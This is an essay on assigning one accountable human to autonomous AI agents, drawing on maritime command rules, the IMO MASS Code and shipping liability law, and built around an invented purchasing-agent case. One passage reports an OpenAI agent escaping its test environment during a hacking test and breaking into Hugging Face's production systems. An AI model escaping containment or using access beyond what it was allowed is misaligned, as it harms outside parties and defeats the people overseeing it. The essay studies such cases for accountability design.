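# Assigning a single accountable human for the actions of autonomous AI agents: what maritime and tort law show

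## The people behind a ship and behind an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use them to buy stock, answer customers and change computer systems. Several firms usually have a part in what one agent does, so when it causes harm, each can blame another. One remedy is to make a single named person answerable for the agent. Maritime law has long taken this approach by putting one person, the master, in command of a ship, and it kept doing so as owners, managers and office staff took over many of the master's decisions. Tort law, which decides who must compensate whom for harm outside a contract, has also dealt with harm that one person does while working for another.

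### Who runs a merchant ship

The registered owner of a merchant ship is the company listed as owner in the register of the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies and whose law governs it first. That company often owns only one ship and has no staff. It hires a ship manager, commonly on the standard contract that the shipping association BIMCO first published in 1988. BIMCO's *SHIPMAN 2024* (2024) lists the services the contract can cover, including crew, technical upkeep, commercial employment of the ship and insurance. Managers may subcontract work with the owner's consent but remain fully liable to the owner for it.

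A charterer hires the ship to carry cargo and usually decides where it goes. A bareboat charterer takes the ship without a crew and operates it much as an owner would. The master is in command on board. A superintendent in the manager's office looks after the condition and repair of several ships, and is often the person ashore the master deals with most.

Safety law assigns responsibility to one company among these parties. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, made the International Safety Management (ISM) Code mandatory in 1998. The *ISM Code* defines the responsible "Company" as the owner, or a manager, bareboat charterer or other party that has taken over the operation of the ship and agreed to take on every duty in the Code. An owner that does not operate the ship must report the full name and details of whoever does to the flag state.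 This ISM company has operational responsibility, meaning the duty to run something safely and step in when needed. It must also appoint a designated person ashore, who links the ship to top management.

### How decisions moved ashore

Most nineteenth-century masters were already employees. According to the Maritime History Archive's *With the Interests of Those Whom He Represents*, masters who owned a share of their ship had become rare in the main British steam fleets by 1903, and specialist managers had begun to appear as the capital invested in shipping grew. Masters still kept their discretion because owners could not direct a ship they could not reach.

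The telegraph let owners reach a ship's master in port, though nobody could reach him between ports. In September 1886 Nathan Lewis, an owner in Yarmouth, Nova Scotia, chartered a tug in San Francisco before his ship had arrived there, and urged its master, Frank Gullison, to take the best freight on offer and leave. Gullison still closed the deal himself. Four years earlier, the captain of the clipper *Cutty Sark* had left New York for Java, expecting to go on to Australia. A message waiting for him in Java redirected the ship to Madras, as Royal Museums Greenwich (2016) recounts from the ship's papers.

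Wireless gradually closed that interval. Ships first carried it mainly to prevent disasters and call for help, according to Shipping Wonders of the World, and for decades a radio officer operated it at fixed hours. Satellite links then made contact possible at any hour. The Nautical Institute's *Communication breakdown* describes masters dealing with a constant flow of messages from owners and charterers, much of it useless to them.

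How far this has limited the master's judgement depends partly on whom one asks. *Mutual disrespect* (Linington, 2019) reports the findings of Cardiff University researchers who made nine voyages, held 400 interviews and analysed some 2,500 questionnaires. Around 2000 most ships faxed a daily report to the office; by 2019 a ship could send its course, speed and engine data ashore continuously. Almost a third of the officers said shore staff had prevented them from acting in the best interests of the crew, and 18 per cent said the same about the interests of the ship. In one case managers resisted a master's request to change course to avoid a typhoon. These are the seafarers' own accounts, and barely a third of them said they always told the office the whole truth, so the distrust was mutual.

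Sunil Kapoor, chief operating officer of a shipping group, has worked on both sides. He gives the example, reported by Cyprus Mail in *Authority and accountability no longer align in modern shipping executive says* (2026), of a refrigerated ship carrying bananas. The crew sent temperature and ventilation logs every day to the charterers and their experts, but nobody replied, and the fruit ripened too early. The captain, who had no expertise in the cargo, then had to explain the loss. Kapoor also recalls a superintendent who insisted that shore staff bear no responsibility at all for accidents. One executive's anecdotes prove little alone, but the IMO also traces the ISM Code to accident investigations in the late 1980s that revealed major errors by management.

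### Who stands behind an AI agent

The developer trains the model that an agent runs on. An integrator turns the model into a working agent by writing its instructions, connecting it to a firm's systems and setting its permissions. The integrator also documents the agent. For smaller companies, *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes an "agent charter" that records the agent's purpose and owner, the data and tools it can access, and the actions it must never take. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work and decides what it may do. A user, perhaps an employee or customer of the deployer, gives it a particular task. Tool providers run the outside services the agent uses, such as a payment system or a database, and a cloud company may host the whole system. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) notes that these parts jointly govern an agent's behaviour, although a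 single party rarely controls them all.

The words for these roles are not settled. The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" for the party that uses the system, as this section does above. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use it for the integrator, the firm that adapts the model for a particular use. A contract that makes "the deployer" answerable could therefore refer to either company.

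*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows how common this division of labour is. It documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting an agent to outside tools, and six, all business platforms, supported a protocol for exchanges between agents. Where a business builds its own agent on such a platform, Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product" of the two, because the platform's provider cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

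Knowledge is divided in the same way. Developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them, while the firm that uses an agent knows its own business but may never hear of a weakness found further up the supply chain. Reed and colleagues suspect that commercial confidentiality prevents much of this knowledge from being shared. They add that some risks arise only when the parts interact, so nobody knows about them before the agent is in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that developers cannot complete risk management in advance.

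So far, an agent resembles a ship with an outside manager, but the likeness weakens when the agent uses sub-agents. An agent can recruit other agents during a task, including agents that other firms run, without a human choosing them. A shipowner selects the manager and reports the manager's name before the voyage, whereas a deployer may learn that another firm's agent took part only after something has gone wrong.

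### The purchasing-agent case

In an invented case that combines these roles, a German retailer uses an AI purchasing agent to keep its shops stocked. A Dutch integrator configured the agent on a US developer's model. The purchasing agent arranges transport through a Singapore logistics firm's AI agent, which reports that a planned sailing is full. The purchasing agent treats this report as a failed delivery and tells the logistics agent to release the remaining bookings. The logistics agent does so, and the purchasing agent cancels the orders without any human's approval. Nothing was wrong with the orders, and a later sailing had space. The supplier had already made the goods and loses 4 million euros.

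| Party | Role | What it controlled | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer | Developer | The training of the model | The retailer's business and the tools attached to the agent |
| Dutch integrator | Integrator | The agent's instructions, connections and technical permissions | The model's training and the logistics firm's agent |
| German retailer | Deployer | The agent's task and its power to cancel orders | How the model would process a report of missing space |
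| Singapore logistics firm | Deployer of the second agent | Its own agent's reports and bookings | What the purchasing agent would do with a report |
| Supplier | Injured party | Its own production | The exchange between the two agents |

### Four meanings of "accountable"

Someone who asks which of these firms is accountable may be asking who had the duty to run the operation safely and to step in, who must explain what happened, who owes the supplier compensation (what lawyers mean by liability), or whom, if anyone, a court, regulator or employer should punish.

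On an old ship, the same man could run the ship, explain an accident and take the punishment for it. In 1862 the master of the steamer *Euphrosyne*, bound from Beirut to Britain, ran it onto rocks on the Spanish coast. He told the official inquiry that he would normally have kept to the open ocean, but a heavy sea had made him hug the shore. His employers had failed to give him an accurate chart of that coast, but he was still punished. The Maritime History Archive reports that he lost the right to serve as a master for a year.

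Suppose a modern ship strikes a breakwater after its crew relied on a bad chart. The manager, as the ISM company, had a duty to ensure that the ship carried good charts. The master, who was asleep at the time, must explain the accident to the investigators. The registered owner pays the port for the breakwater. A court fines the officer of the watch, who had left the bridge. Each of the four is "accountable" in a different sense, so a rule that used only that word would leave it unclear which of them it meant.

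In at least one case involving an AI agent, two of the four roles have already fallen to different parties. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, stresses that no human directed each step, but that OpenAI had set the task, made the model less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. OpenAI ran the operation, but Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed the roughly 17,600 actions involved.

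DeBardeleben also explains why punishment is the exception. A human operator knows before acting that they may lose a job or licence for misconduct. Engineers can retrain an agent or switch it off, but it has no career to protect, so punishment can only deter misconduct if it threatens a person or a firm.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials. So many people contribute to an official decision that it becomes hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected both blaming the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. The person at the top may have had little to do with the decision, and collective blame hides the difference between those who did much and those who did nothing. He wanted to judge each person by their own contribution.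 His objection matters for any scheme that names one accountable person, because such a scheme can easily become another way of blaming whoever is at the top.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the "responsibility gap". A machine that learns can act in ways its manufacturer could not foresee. The manufacturer therefore has little control over those acts, and blaming it for them seems unfair. According to the summary in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their acts. This gap could arise even for an inventor working alone, whereas the problem of many hands can arise in an organisation even if all its tools are predictable. The purchasing-agent case has both problems, because four firms contributed and none of them foresaw how the two agents would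 interact.

Philosophers disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "fatalists", who think that nothing can close it, from "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can absorb it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, question how people describe the failure. They argue that saying a system acted "autonomously" ends the inquiry too early, because humans defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. This is partly persuasive. Somebody at the retailer or the integrator let the purchasing agent cancel orders without approval, and an investigator could find out who. But that decision may have been reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, in which case the person helped cause the failure but does not deserve much blame for it.

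Someone can be liable for a harm even when no one can be blamed for it. Later philosophers divided Matthias's gap into four, which *AUDITA* (2026) lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, but compensation is not among them. The law often makes a party pay without blaming it, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong under vicarious liability. Courts and lawmakers have begun to treat the output of AI in a similar way. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which the court regarded as an expression of the company's own business. A United Nations model law on automated contracting makes the user of a contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.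 A country that adopted this rule could treat the cancellations as the retailer's own act even if nobody at the retailer had foreseen them. The retailer might answer that a supplier who received a sudden mass cancellation should have telephoned to check.

The reply has limits. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for an agent or a machine is not absolute and depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions were taken, so part of Matthias's problem is still unsolved. Rossini (2026) finds in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, above all for developers. A payment of 4 million euros would also not give the supplier an explanation or give anyone the duty to stop the next wrong cancellation.

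Recent writers disagree about whether one party should bear all the responsibility. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, gives ultimate responsibility for an agent to its owner, arguing that whoever receives a service chooses whether to accept and act on it. In the invented case, that would be the retailer. Reed and colleagues object that placing the full burden on any one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the firm that uses the agent as the main responsible party and give the developer and the integrator duties that match what each knew and could have prevented.

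## Keeping one master in command at any moment

Reed and colleagues propose dividing duties among several firms, but that division does not determine who can step in while an agent is running. On a ship, that person is the master, whom maritime rules allow to act on safety without asking permission. Under the newest of these rules, even a ship with no crew should have exactly one master at any moment.

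### What the master can decide alone

Paragraph 5.2 of the ISM Code requires an ISM company to state in its safety management system, the written procedures by which it runs its ships, that the master has "overriding authority" and the responsibility to make decisions about safety and pollution prevention. The master may also ask the company for any necessary help. According to shipinspection.eu, this authority applies in normal conditions as well as in emergencies, so a master can overrule the office on a safety matter without declaring an emergency.

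The master's authority does not extend to commercial matters. The owner or charterer still decides what the ship carries and at what price. BCFMWU's *Job Description Master* (2025), from the website of a Canadian ferry workers' union, lets the master take any decision they consider necessary for the safety of life and the marine environment. The master is also the owner's direct representative, whose actions usually bind the owner. The master must therefore protect the owner's interests too, and this duty conflicts with the one to keep the ship safe whenever the safe choice costs money.

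The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, addresses that conflict in chapter V, regulation 34-1. The owner, the charterer, the ISM company and everyone else are forbidden to prevent or restrict the master from taking a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life or protection of the marine environment. Because the test is the master's own judgement, the rule still binds a company whose experts ashore disagree. In practice the protection is incomplete. The officers in the Cardiff survey who complained of interference from shore staff were working under this regulation. The regulation also does not mention dismissal, so a master who defies an owner may still worry about the next contract.

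Some duties fall on the master personally. Leite Neves da Luz gives the duty to rescue as an example in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges every state to require the masters of its ships to help people in danger at sea, and to go to them as fast as possible where that is reasonable. An owner cannot release the master from this duty by ordering the ship to keep to its schedule.

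### Two people in charge of Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig owned by Transocean, was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico when an explosion killed eleven people on 20 April 2010. The rig sank two days later. It was registered in the Marshall Islands and had both a master, Curt Kuchta, and an offshore installation manager, Jimmy Harrell. According to Bryant's Maritime Blog (2011), the installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the master was in charge when it was under way or in an emergency.

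Command could therefore change without anyone handing it over. While the rig was attached to a well, authority passed from Harrell to Kuchta when a problem became an emergency, and the people on the bridge had to recognise that moment during a blowout.

The urgent decision that night was whether to disconnect the rig from the well. According to Awesome Stories, a popular retelling and not a strong source, the subsea engineer Christopher Pleasant stood at the disconnect panel and told a colleague that he needed permission. The colleague asked Daun Winslow, a Transocean manager on board, who agreed. Somebody then shouted that Pleasant could not disconnect without approval from Harrell, the installation manager. Harrell gave the order when he reached the bridge.

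At the official hearings, Winslow testified that the master had asked him whether to order the disconnect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010). Winslow said he replied, "If you haven't disconnected by now, please do." Captain Hung Nguyen, who chaired the investigation board, observed that the crew seemed to be looking to Winslow for direction even though he was outside the chain of command.

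Ships and Oil's *Deepwater Horizon Part 3* recounts that the dual command was one of the investigators' first lines of inquiry. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), as quoted by Professional Mariner, traced it to a "clerical error" by the flag state, the Marshall Islands. The flag state had listed the rig as a self-propelled drilling unit instead of a dynamically positioned vessel, meaning one that holds its place with computer-controlled thrusters. The error allowed Transocean to set up the dual command, and the confusion this caused may have delayed the disconnect. The rig nevertheless held every certificate that American, Marshall Islands and international rules required. The Republic of the Marshall Islands Maritime Administrator's *RMI DWH Investigation Report* presents the flag state's separate inquiry,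 which drew on testimony from the joint investigation.

It is less certain whether the delay changed the outcome. The Associated Press' *Workers describe bureaucracy, technical failures before Gulf rig exploded* found accounts of both deference to the chain of command and failed equipment in dozens of witness statements. When the crew finally had permission and threw the switch, there was no hydraulic power to work the machinery. An earlier order might have come while the machinery still had power, or the first explosion might already have disabled it. There is good evidence that people hesitated over whose order counted, but only weak evidence that a single commander would have saved the rig.

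Drilling at sea did not make this arrangement inevitable either. Nguyen compared the operation to a "three legged stool" of installation manager, master and BP representative, and suggested that having a separate installation manager and master was standard in the industry. gCaptain, a shipping news site, disputed that it was standard.

### What a master can delegate

A ship without a crew could easily cause the same confusion, because people in several places may be able to steer it. A joint working group set up by three IMO committees met in May 2024 to study the question. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records the group's main conclusion that a master may delegate certain tasks and functions, but not the overriding responsibility and authority. A master can let a remote operator steer or a program watch for other ships,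 but is still responsible for the ship's safety if either does it badly.

The group had already agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master with the means to intervene, and that this master might not need to be on board. But one delegation argued that the ISM Code, as drafted, implied a master on the ship, and that moving responsibility ashore without clear conditions could undermine the existing rules.

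Lost connections caused the most difficulty. If the master is ashore and the link fails, the master cannot reach the ship or the people on board. One suggestion was that somebody on board with a master's qualifications should take over the master's tasks until the link returned. Others replied that a certificate alone would not settle whether a person could step into the role. Another objection was that if remote masters change several times a day, each may hold command too briefly to exercise it properly. Those who raised it acknowledged that masters also change often on ferries. But a ferry master usually takes over a familiar ship on a familiar route, whereas a remote master could take over a ship they have never boarded in waters they do not know.

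### What the MASS Code provides

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee answered some of these points in May 2026, when it adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* by resolution MSC.595(111). The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, where the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It is not mandatory, and its provisions use "should" where a binding code would use "shall". It defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, but the master has to be human.

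Six consecutive provisions deal with the master. Under 14.2.1.10, the master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation. Under 14.2.1.11, the master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. Under 14.2.1.12, the master is to be on board if crew or other persons are. This removes the working group's hardest case, but read literally, it would also bring the master aboard whenever a technician sails with the ship to repair a pump.

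Provision 14.2.1.13 allows several masters to be operationally responsible during one voyage, but 14.2.1.14 allows only one at a time. When command passes to a centre, within a centre or between centres, 14.2.1.15 calls for enough time, resources and procedures for the new master to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre before assuming responsibility. The Code sets no minimum time for the handover or for a period of command, so it only partly answers the objection about short watches. Provision 14.2.1.15 also does not mention a handover from a centre back to a master on board.

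Under a separate rule in chapter 18, only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show clearly which place has control. It should also be possible to transfer control during a failure or an emergency. On Deepwater Horizon, the emergency was supposed to change who was in command. Under the Code, an emergency does not change who is master, though the master and other designated operators should be able to take control of the ship until it is over.

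Under paragraph 8.7, human oversight should accompany responsibility. The people who manage the ship should be able to understand what its systems report, check the systems' decisions where appropriate, and override them. They should always be ready to take over an autonomous function, with ample time and enough information to do so. Other chapters give the master particular powers. For example, the navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval, and the master should receive alerts at all times.

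The override in 16.5 has to be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and able to give a person control immediately. If nobody can use it because the connection has failed, the ship may have to enter what paragraph 8.4 calls a fallback state, a condition defined in advance in which the ship avoids harm until normal operation can resume. Depending on the ship and the waters, that might mean slowing down or anchoring. Designers should assess the risks of each fallback state and be able to test how the ship enters and leaves it.

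Paragraph 9.10 calls for logs detailed enough for investigators to reconstruct a complete record of the ship's operation, including remote operation and automated decisions. The ship or centre should keep these data for at least 30 days, a short period for a loss discovered late. The paragraph does not expressly require the logs to show who was master at each moment, but a record without this would hardly be complete.

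The Code does not include the working group's distinction between tasks and responsibility. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the committee saw no need, for now, for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks. The Code requires the master's overriding authority to be maintained and calls for a description of which human or software agent performs each function and who supervises it. To find out which tasks a master may not delegate, one still has to look in other treaties and national law.

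A master can also hold the office without being able to do the job. Leite Neves da Luz calls this a "capability gap", in which someone has operational responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention that it requires. For example, a master ashore cannot pull anyone from the water unless the ship carries equipment that works without a crew. He also stresses that the Code deals with operational responsibility and does not settle civil or criminal liability.

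All of this is still largely untested. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, but several delegations thought that unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. In the meantime governments are to gather evidence in an "experience-building phase". The working group at the May session ran out of time to discuss how this phase should work, so the committee deferred the discussion to its next session. According to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), that session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, so there was no outcome as of early December. Leite Neves da Luz would use the phase to test transfers of command, weak connections and overrides under time pressure, because near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages.

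### One named person for each running agent

Adapted to AI agents, these rules could require one named person to have operational responsibility for an agent at every moment it is running, and to keep that responsibility until a successor accepts it. That person would be able to stop the agent without its cooperation or a manager's consent. If nobody holds the role, or the person who holds it cannot reach the agent, the agent would enter a safe state that the deployer defined in advance.

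The first difficulty is deciding what counts as one agent. A ship's hull makes it easy to count as one vessel, but a purchasing agent may start a dozen sub-agents in a minute and close them again. It is sensible to treat an agent and everything it starts on the deployer's own systems as one unit, since the deployer can stop all of it at once. An agent that belongs to another firm needs its own named person. In the purchasing-agent case, the German retailer and the Singapore logistics firm would each name one, and neither person would command both agents. Similarly, when two ships meet at sea, neither master commands both, but the masters follow a common set of collision rules. The two companies' agents had no such rules to follow when one of them reported that a sailing was full.

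Responsibility should pass only when the incoming manager accepts it. A rota may name someone who is ill, has swapped shifts or does not know they are on duty, and the previous manager may already have gone home. If the outgoing manager remains responsible until the successor accepts, a missed handover still leaves someone in charge. Before accepting, the successor should learn what the agent is doing, which actions it has started but not finished, what limits apply and which alerts are still open. Each handover also needs a record.

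The means of stopping the agent should meet the same tests as a ship's override. Typing "stop" into the agent's own chat window is not independent, because the agent has to read the message and act on it. Withdrawing its access to the ordering system is better because that works even if the agent misunderstands. The named person also needs something like the protection that SOLAS gives a master. An employee who must ring the sales director before stopping a profitable agent is in much the same position as the crew who turned to Winslow for permission. The protection would be narrow, as it is at sea, covering a decision to stop the agent for fear of harm but not the choice of the firm's suppliers.

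The safe state goes beyond what the MASS Code requires. Under the Code, a ship enters its fallback state when it leaves the conditions in which it can operate safely or, if necessary, when a connection fails. The Code has no express provision for a ship without a master, presumably because its drafters assumed there would always be one. That assumption is riskier for software, because an agent can keep running on a rented server for months after the employee who set it up has left the firm.

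Stopping everything can be unsafe for both ships and agents. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable. The deployer therefore has to choose a safe state for each kind of task. A purchasing agent, for example, might finish the current entry, leave existing orders in place, send nothing new and call a human.

### An agent that runs overnight

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent works through the night, when nobody is in the buying department. The simplest arrangement is for the daytime buyer to remain the named person while asleep. A ship's master also stays responsible while asleep, which works because an officer keeps watch and can wake the master. The buyer has only a telephone alert, and the agent could cancel several hundred orders before the buyer responds, so the agent would have to wait for an answer before doing anything it could not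 undo.

The alternative is a handover to a night manager, with a deputy on call. The night might then go like this, starting from the report of a full sailing that caused the trouble in the original case:

| Time | What happens | Named person | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:40 | The buyer explains the open orders, limits and alerts to the night manager | Buyer | Place orders, but ask before cancelling any |
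| 17:55 | The night manager accepts the role | Night manager | The same |
| 01:10 | The logistics agent reports a full sailing, and the purchasing agent asks to cancel the orders | Night manager | Wait for an answer |
| 01:20 | The night manager's connection fails | Night manager, who cannot reach the agent | Enter the safe state and call the deputy |
| 01:45 | The deputy reads the log and accepts the role | Deputy | Place orders, but ask before cancelling any |
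| 02:00 | The night manager's connection returns | Deputy | The same |

The arrangement in the last row prevents a small version of the Deepwater Horizon problem. If the role returned automatically to the night manager at 02:00, the night manager and the deputy might both give orders, or each might leave the decision to the other. The night manager therefore needs a new handover to get the role back, and the system should show both of them who holds it. The retailer must also agree beforehand that the deputy may take over without the night manager's consent, since a person who has lost contact cannot give it.

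In this version, the orders are still in place when the deputy finds space on a later sailing, and the supplier loses nothing. This is mainly because the agent must ask before cancelling. With the original permissions, it would have cancelled the orders at 01:10 and the night manager would have learned of it afterwards. Naming a person gives somebody the duty to insist on such a limit beforehand, and gives the supplier somebody to phone at night.

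If the deputy did not answer until seven in the morning, the agent would stay in its safe state all night, miss that night's orders and leave some shelves empty. After one such night, a retailer might be tempted to redefine the safe state as continuing to operate normally. Under the MASS Code, designers have to show that a fallback state keeps the situation from getting worse, and the flag state considers fallback states as part of certification. A retailer applying the adapted rule on its own would have no such outside check.

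Short watches are harder to deal with. Suppose three managers share the night. The first notices that the agent has recorded a full sailing as a failed delivery, but thinks the error is unimportant. The third is in charge when the agent asks to cancel the orders, and approves because the record shows a failure. The third manager is operationally responsible for the approval, but the first still has to explain why nobody corrected the record. Each handover was valid, but no one saw the whole sequence. The retailer could reduce this risk by changing managers between batches of orders instead of at fixed hours, so that one person follows each batch from beginning to end. That is impossible when an agent's task lasts several weeks, so each new manager has to rely on what the previous one thought worth mentioning.

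## Making the shipowner pay for the crew's mistakes

Few ship's masters could pay for a ship they had sunk, just as none of the three managers who share the retailer's night watch could pay a supplier 4 million euros. Maritime law therefore usually makes the owner pay for the mistakes of the master who commands the ship, often through an insurer and only up to a limit.

### Liability for the master and crew

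In most countries, someone whose property is damaged by a ship has to show that somebody was at fault, such as an officer who turned too late. Vicarious liability makes the shipowner pay for the officer's fault even if the shipowner did nothing wrong. Comité Maritime International's *Measures to Address Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2024), a paper from an association that promotes uniform maritime law, describes this as essential for claimants, because employees generally cannot afford substantial compensation. The paper uses "shipowner" to mean whichever company is liable for operating the ship, which may be a manager or a charterer.

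The rule also covers some people the owner does not employ. Countries differ on how far it extends, but often the owner must have some insight into the work or control over it. Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, gives the example of pilots, who guide ships through harbours and are usually independent contractors. British law makes the owner liable for a pilot's mistakes even where the port requires the ship to take one. The pilot's liability is capped at £1,000, so a claimant would gain little by suing the pilot.

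Vicarious liability still depends on someone's fault. If two ships collide and nobody was careless, each owner normally bears their own loss.

### Claims against the ship itself

A judgment against a foreign company that has one ship and no staff can be hard to collect. Maritime courts therefore let a claimant bring the case against the ship itself. The court arrests the ship in port and holds it until the owner provides security, such as a bank guarantee. If the owner doesn't, the court can sell the ship to pay the claims. The owner loses money every day the ship is idle, and so has a reason to respond to the claim.

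In November 2026 a New Orleans judge refused to release the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt*, which had run into a docked river cruise ship (The Maritime Executive, *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities*, 2026). The tanker's owners were asking the court to limit their liability.

Arresting the ship works only if it is still afloat and enters a court's jurisdiction. The ship may also be worth far less than the damage, especially after an oil spill.

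### One payer for oil spills

Governments agreed on a stricter scheme for tanker spills, the Civil Liability Convention. *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (IOPC Funds, 2025) reproduces the current version, which dates from 1992. The convention makes the registered owner liable for pollution damage without proof of fault, except in a few cases, such as an act of war, an exceptional natural disaster, or damage that a third party caused entirely and on purpose.

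The Convention also channels claims to that owner by barring claims against most other parties. A fisherman whose catch is ruined cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the manager or the charterer, unless that person meant to cause the damage or was reckless and knew that it would probably result. An owner with no staff therefore has to pay, even though a manager who runs the ship as its ISM company is usually not liable to the fisherman.

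The owner can afterwards try to recover the money from whoever was to blame, but such claims can be slow. The owners and operators of the *Dali*, the container ship that brought down a Baltimore bridge in March 2024, sued its builder, Hyundai. More than two years after the accident, a US court decided that the case should be heard elsewhere, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*. Under channelling, the owner bears this kind of delay instead of the victims.

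Channelling liability to the owner would be of little use if the owner couldn't pay, so a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance or another financial guarantee up to the owner's limit of liability, and carry a certificate to prove it. States that have joined the Convention must require this cover of every such tanker that uses their ports, even if its flag state never joined.

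Victims can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer cannot use the owner's bankruptcy or breach of the policy as a reason to refuse, but it can refuse if the owner caused the damage by wilful misconduct. The insurer does not have to pay more than the liability limit, even if the owner has lost the right to limit its own liability.

When the owner's share is not enough, an international fund adds to it. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay for this fund, which brings the total available for one spill to 203 million special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of account set by the International Monetary Fund. A further fund, which countries can choose to join, raises the total to 750 million SDR. The IOPC Funds, describing their own work, call the system "highly successful" and report that they have dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1 billion.

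### How the cap works

Limitation of liability also applies to ordinary accidents such as collisions. The owner accepts or disputes liability as usual, but asks the court to cap the total payment for all claims from the accident. The rule's effect depends heavily on its details, as two versions of it show.

The US version dates from 1851. The U.S. Code's *General limit of liability* caps what an owner pays at the value of the ship and its "pending freight", roughly what the ship earns on that voyage. According to *US Limitation of Liability Act (46 USC section 183)*, a briefing from the shipowners' insurer UK P&I Club, the ship is valued after the collision, so worse damage to the ship may reduce what its owner has to pay.

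The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in *The Main v. Williams*, after the steamship *Main* hit the *Montana* near Baltimore in 1889. The claim against the *Main* far exceeded the ship's value, so its owner, a German shipping line, asked the court to cap its liability. The ship's agreed value was $70,000, and appraisers put the freight at $1,577.38. The parties then disputed what counted as freight.

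A ship that sinks may be worth almost nothing afterward. For most seagoing ships, US law therefore guarantees at least $420 per ton for deaths and injuries, or $21 million for a 50,000-ton ship. It sets no minimum for property claims.

Most of the world's shipping comes under the other version, the 1976 Limitation Convention as amended in 1996. Its cap depends on the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, so a wreck has the same cap as an undamaged ship. IMO's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)* gives the current rates. For property claims against a ship of 50,000 gross tons, they produce this result:

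| Part of the tonnage | Rate | Amount (SDR) |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 tons | Fixed sum | 1,510,000 |
| Next 28,000 tons | 604 SDR per ton | 16,912,000 |
| Last 20,000 tons | 453 SDR per ton | 9,060,000 |
| Total | | 27,482,000 |

The IMF's *Currency units per SDR for December 2026* (2026) lists one SDR at $1.33687 on 3 December 2026, so the cap is about $36.7 million. Claimants share this sum in proportion to their losses. If the valid property claims come to $110 million, each claimant receives about a third of their claim. Claims for death and injury have a separate limit, which is twice as high for this ship.

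### How an owner loses the cap

Under the US Act, the cap covers only losses without the owner's "privity or knowledge", meaning the owner neither took part in what caused the accident nor knew about it. The owner has to prove this. In cases of injury or death, the Act treats the owner as knowing whatever the master, superintendent or managing agent knew at or before the start of the voyage.

Article 4 of the 1976 Convention protects the owner much more. The claimant has to prove that the loss resulted from the owner's personal act or omission, and that the owner either intended that loss or acted recklessly, knowing it would probably happen. In *Pushing the limits*, Carey (2024) describes this as part of a bargain in which owners accepted higher limits in return for a cap that is almost impossible to break. She finds only two cases in which claimants have broken it.

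Suppose a superintendent knows before departure that a ship's steering is faulty but lets it sail. The steering fails, and the ship hits a ferry, injuring passengers on board. Under the US Act, the superintendent's knowledge counts as the owner's, so the owner cannot cap the injury claims. Under Article 4, the passengers would have to show both that the superintendent's conduct was the owner's own and that the superintendent knew an accident was probable, not just possible.

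In 2021 the IMO's Assembly made this protection explicit by adopting an interpretation that describes the cap on the owner's liability as "virtually unbreakable". Breaking the cap requires conduct by the owner that is worse than gross negligence, and the conduct of the master and crew is irrelevant. A master's recklessness can therefore make the owner liable without removing the cap.

### The arguments over the cap

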